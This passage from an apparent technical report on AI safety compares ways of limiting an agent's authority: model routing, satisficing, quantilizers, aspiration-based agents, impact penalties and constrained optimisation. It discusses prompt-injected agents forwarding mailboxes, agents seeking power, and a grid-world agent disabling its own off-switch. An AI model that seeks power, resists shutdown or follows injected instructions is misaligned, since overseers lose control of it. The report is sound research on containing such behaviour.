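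A router can choose a model for each task, or even for each step. *AgentRouter* (2026) reports 72% lower costs with less than a 3% loss of quality in tests on 2,400 agent runs. But choosing the cheapest adequate model at each step can raise the total cost, because a cheap step can lead to expensive repairs later (*Agentic Routing*, 2026). *RSI-Router* (2026) notes that a small model that fails part of a task may succeed when given written instructions for that part.

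These routers are designed to save money and may not reduce an agent's authority much. According to *AgentRouter*, the steps that need a strong model include initial planning and handling ambiguous input. The strongest model would then still decide what the agent does, and an injected instruction that reached one of those steps could be carried out with that model's full ability. To reduce the grant, the deployer has to make the strong model unavailable for the whole task and check that the weaker one still meets p₀.

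### When a weaker model is more dangerous

A weaker model may also make more mistakes with the permissions it has. Suppose a strong model makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its actions and a weaker model in 0.5%. Over 200 actions, about 82% of the strong model's runs would contain no serious mistake, compared with 37% of the weaker model's. This difference matters more in longer tasks. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), which compares models by energy, cost and time, likewise finds that the better choice can change with the length of the task and is sometimes the larger model.

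Tests described earlier give the objection some support. In *Permission Denied*, most agents needed administrator access to reach 70% success, but two reached it without that access, so a weaker model can need more permissions. The small Qwen3-8B chose high-privilege tools far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and injected instructions misled GPT-4o more often than the newer GPT-5.4. These comparisons don't show that strength made the difference, because the models also differ in training, and additional training alone more than halved the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose high-privilege tools.

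On the other side, a strong model can do more damage once an attacker has redirected it. Which model is safer depends on how much skill the attack requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker model follows 10% of injected instructions and the stronger one 2%:

| Attack | Weaker model completes it, if it tries | Stronger model completes it, if it tries | Overall success, weaker | Overall success, stronger |
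|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward a mailbox | 95% | 100% | 9.5% | 2% |
| Exploit an unknown software flaw | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |

Forwarding a mailbox takes almost no skill, so the weaker model can do it too, and the stronger model is safer because it is harder to mislead. With either model, removing the permission to send email would protect the deployer better than changing the model's ability. The weaker model's limits do protect the deployer against harmful actions that take great skill, such as exploiting an unknown flaw.

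Removing one subject from a model's knowledge avoids part of this trade-off. An accounting agent that knows no virology should be no worse at spotting a suspicious invoice, whereas a smaller model might be worse at both virology and spotting invoices. If the deployer chooses a smaller model, a run should count as successful toward p₀ only if the agent finishes the task without a serious mistake. Otherwise the smaller model could pass the test by completing enough tasks, no matter how much damage it did in the rest.

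## Do agents built to meet a target take less power than agents built to maximise?

Permissions, approvals and smaller models all limit an agent without changing how it chooses between plans. Researchers have also tried to build restraint into that choice, mostly in work from before companies deployed language-model agents. An agent that stops when its work is good enough should have less use for extra authority than one that always tries to do better. But a target doesn't guarantee restraint, because plans that take more power than necessary can also meet it. The designer still has to decide how the agent chooses among the plans that meet the target.

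### Confined systems and bounded tasks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "capability control", which limits what a powerful AI system can do, from methods that shape its goals. Capability control included confinement (cutting the system off from the outside world), stunting (limiting its abilities or information) and tripwires (tests that shut it down if it shows signs of dangerous behaviour). Developers now use milder versions on ordinary agents, such as sandboxes and filtered training data. Bostrom saw capability control as temporary, because a sufficiently capable system might get around it.

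Other writers proposed limiting the tasks given to AI. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "task-directed" AI likewise carries out limited tasks that people give it, using limited effort.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) combines confinement with a bounded task. Its agent works in a closed room and gets no more reward for an episode once the door opens, so power over the outside world is no use to it. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent eventually reaches human-level intelligence without seeking such power. For the period before that, the paper offers only informal arguments.

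### Satisficing

A bounded task can still have many solutions, some much more drastic than others. The economist Herbert Simon studied "satisficing" designs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes these as deliberating until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent with a target of nine paperclips. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, and doesn't go on to turn everything else into paperclips.

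Suppose an agent must fix an average of at least six software faults a day and can work in three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Way of working | Faults fixed per day | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each fault separately | 4 | 0 |
| Change shared settings | 7 | 5 |
| Take over the release system | 10 | 9 |

A maximiser takes over the release system. A satisficer can use either of the last two methods, since both exceed six. If it picks one at random, its average harm is 7, only a little less than the maximiser's 9.

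An agent built to meet a target could also build a maximiser to do the work, because that would meet the target too. And if the designer asks for the highest possible *probability* of reaching the target, the agent becomes a maximiser itself. If the target is a number of paperclips, for example, it may keep recounting them, or acquire resources in case something goes wrong. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an agent able to take many actions may seek power even when it has more effective means to its goal, as long as power raises its chances of success.

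In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli proved that an agent can tend to seek power without maximising anything. Its decision-making only has to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it to different outcomes.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal is a random ranking of the four outcomes, a maximiser stays on 75% of the time. Now suppose two of the four outcomes, chosen at random, are good enough, and a satisficer picks one of the two at random. It also stays on 75% of the time. If it instead shuts down whenever shutting down is good enough, it stays on only 50% of the time, or 25% if three of the outcomes are good enough. The lower target reduces the agent's power only when the agent also follows a rule to prefer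 less power. Designers don't choose goals at random, so these percentages don't predict how often a real agent would stay on.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer draws an action at random from a trusted source instead of choosing freely among good-enough actions. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the design. The agent starts with a base distribution γ, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness, keeps the best fraction q and picks one at random according to its weight in γ.

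Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each surviving action by 1/q. The probability Q(a) that a quantilizer takes action a is therefore limited by

> Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and no harm is negative, then multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

> expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

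With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of drawing a plan from the base distribution γ. Suppose γ contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one that scores highest is catastrophic. A maximiser always chooses that plan. The quantilizer picks at random from the top 100, so it chooses the catastrophic plan one time in 100, compared with one time in 1,000 for a random draw from γ. Building a maximiser would also be a way to meet the target, but the quantilizer will rarely choose to build one if γ makes that very unlikely.

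If a deployer fixes performance first, the required success rate determines q. Suppose a share s of the base plans succeed and the agent ranks all of these above the failures. A success rate of p₀ then requires q to be at most s/p₀, so the best available limit on harm is p₀/s times the base level. With p₀ = 90%, that limit is 3 times the base level if 30% of base plans succeed, 90 times if 1% do, and 90,000 times if only one in 100,000 does. The bound is therefore most useful for work that people can already do fairly often, and nearly useless for work that takes unusual ingenuity.

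The bound is also useless if ordinary actions are dangerous, since ten times a 10% chance of disaster is 100%. It weakens, too, when the agent makes a series of decisions. If each draw can make an action ten times as likely, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely. Harms that arise separately at each step only add up, so their total stays within the factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, generalising a version that assumes harms arise separately in this way.

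Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much *good* the agent's measure of success leaves out. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in some human actions could offset large hidden harms in others, so the average would look acceptable while the quantilizer might select mostly the harmful ones. If the hidden benefits are unlimited, plain imitation of the human gives the best guarantee.

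Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. Every task had a flawed measure of success that an optimiser could exploit. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the optimiser made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimisers by the true measure on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball.

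All of this depends on a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and asks where such heaps come from. A language model could supply the base distribution, since a deployer can sample 100 plans from it and pick at random from the best ten. But safety is then measured against the model's usual behaviour, and an injected instruction in its input could change which plans it produces. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

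### Aspiration-based agents

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that an agent should use the freedom a target leaves it to act more safely. Their agent receives an "aspiration", a range of acceptable values for the expected result, and meets it without maximising. Jobst Heitzig, a co-author, leads much of the work on these designs.

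With a single measure of success, the agent first picks any action it likes, for example the safest. If that action's expected result is too low, the agent mixes it with one whose result is too high, giving the first action as much probability as the aspiration allows. In the fault-fixing example, with an aspiration of exactly six, the safest action is to patch faults separately, which fixes four. If the agent balances this with changing shared settings, it patches with probability p, where

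> 4p + 7(1 − p) = 6

This gives p = 1/3. The average harm is 2/3 × 5, or about 3.3, less than half the satisficer's 7.

If the agent instead balances patching with taking over the release system, it can patch on two days in three, and the average harm falls to 3. But it gets this lower average by taking the most dangerous action on one day in three. A deployer who considers that action unacceptable has to exclude it with a ceiling before the agent starts averaging.

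Results on individual days can also be poor even when the average is acceptable, since this agent fixes either four or seven faults a day and never six. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep this variation small.

On longer tasks, the agent updates its aspiration after every step. If it needs ten units in total and gets seven from the first step, it aims for three from the rest. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total stays within the original aspiration range if that range was achievable at the start. An aspiration can also cover several measures. For example, a designer could require that a wanted event have a probability of at least α and an unwanted event a probability of at most β, which resembles a performance requirement with a ceiling.

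One of their proposed safety criteria comes close to measuring authority. The "disordering potential" of a situation is how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there, whether deliberately or by malfunctioning. When every action has only one possible outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. An agent that prefers low values avoids situations where it could do a great deal, even if it has no plan to do so.

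The guarantee applies to a finite process that never returns to an earlier state, and the agent needs an accurate model of it. Dima and colleagues ran numerical tests in small random environments to measure how much computing the method takes, but they didn't test whether the safety criteria reduce harm.

### Penalties on side effects and power

A designer can instead keep a maximiser and charge it for its effects on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose the goal

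> U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R measures the agent's impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To measure impact, they compare the expected future with one in which nobody ever switched the agent on. They would describe each future by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, in the hope that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

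Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with the penalty weight μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent becomes useful. They doubt that this performance-first search is safe, because the agent might do nothing at a million successive settings and then do something dangerous at the next one.

The fault-fixing agent behaves this way if R is the harm in the table. When μ is above 2/3, it patches faults separately and misses the target. When μ is just below 2/3, it takes over the release system. Changing shared settings would meet the target with less harm than a takeover, but this method doesn't have the highest score at any value of μ, so lowering μ more slowly would not make the agent choose it.

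"Attainable utility preservation" penalises changes in the agent's own abilities. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and calculate how well it could achieve each one after an action a and after doing nothing. The reward becomes

> task reward − λ × (total change in ability) / (total ability after doing nothing)

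An action that doubles the agent's ability to achieve every extra goal therefore incurs a penalty of λ, which was 0.67 in most of the experiments. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it covers acquiring power as well as breaking things.

They tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, with episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent had to avoid side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The full method got the best outcome in all five worlds, while an ordinary learner did so in two. One world tested power directly, because the agent could disable its own off-switch. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the switch, while the full version left it alone. Another version that planned ahead also left the switch alone, but a simpler one that learned without a model of the world failed this test.

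Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that its reward ignored. They compared it with the same learning method without a penalty:

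| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, with random growth | 39% | 11% higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

One extra goal, generated from random exploration, was enough to produce these results. The agent sometimes earned more reward under the penalty, which suggests that restraint doesn't always reduce performance. With a large enough penalty, however, the agent stopped moving. The researchers tested the agents in their training environments, and they measured damage (disturbed green cells) rather than power.

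### Minimising a cost above a reward floor

Penalties leave the designer to guess an exchange rate between performance and harm. A constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, replaces the exchange rate with a limit. Researchers usually maximise the expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit c₀. The performance-first version swaps them:

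> minimise expected cost, with expected reward ≥ r₀

If cost measures the authority an agent uses and reward measures task success, this is the deployer's problem from the start of the report, but the agent solves it while it works. In the fault-fixing example, with r₀ = 6, an agent that has to use the same method every day changes shared settings, which no penalty weight could make it do. An agent that can vary its method prefers the mixture that includes takeovers and has an average harm of 3. If a second constraint rules out takeovers, the agent returns to a mixture of patching and changing shared settings, with an average harm of 3.3.

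The floor removes the need to guess μ, but the designer still has to specify the cost. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used random goals because, they argue, designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints. An agent that minimises an incomplete cost will tend to favour actions whose harms the designer left out of it.

### Language-model agents

Game-playing programs are very different from agents that read email and write code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that general limits on how hard an agent optimises will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict harmless planning as well as harmful planning. A deployer who needs only 80% success may accept that loss, though probably not if competitors offer 95%.

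The same paper presents training on short-term results as more promising. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues trained language-model agents using feedback on each step that didn't depend on what happened later. This avoided forms of cheating that need several steps to work. In one task, the agent wrote software tests and then code to pass them. An agent trained on the final result could learn to write tests that are easy to pass. The experiment didn't measure whether the agents acquired less authority.

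Tu and Tu's training against excess authority is a closer test of a penalty, and it had little effect on tasks unlike those used in training. This is a serious weakness for any restraint that an agent has to learn. A deployer can check that a credential doesn't allow deletion, but can't inspect a model to confirm that it has learned not to delete things.

Built-in restraint is still useful when the deployer can't make the agent's grant any smaller. The smallest grant Xu found for managing Firebase projects allows 248 operations, including ones the agent's task doesn't need. Restraint is less reliable against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent may apply it to the attacker's goal and achieve that goal with few side effects. The quantilizer is a partial exception. Its bound holds however the agent ranks its actions, so it would still hold after a hijacking if the attacker's text couldn't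 affect the base distribution.
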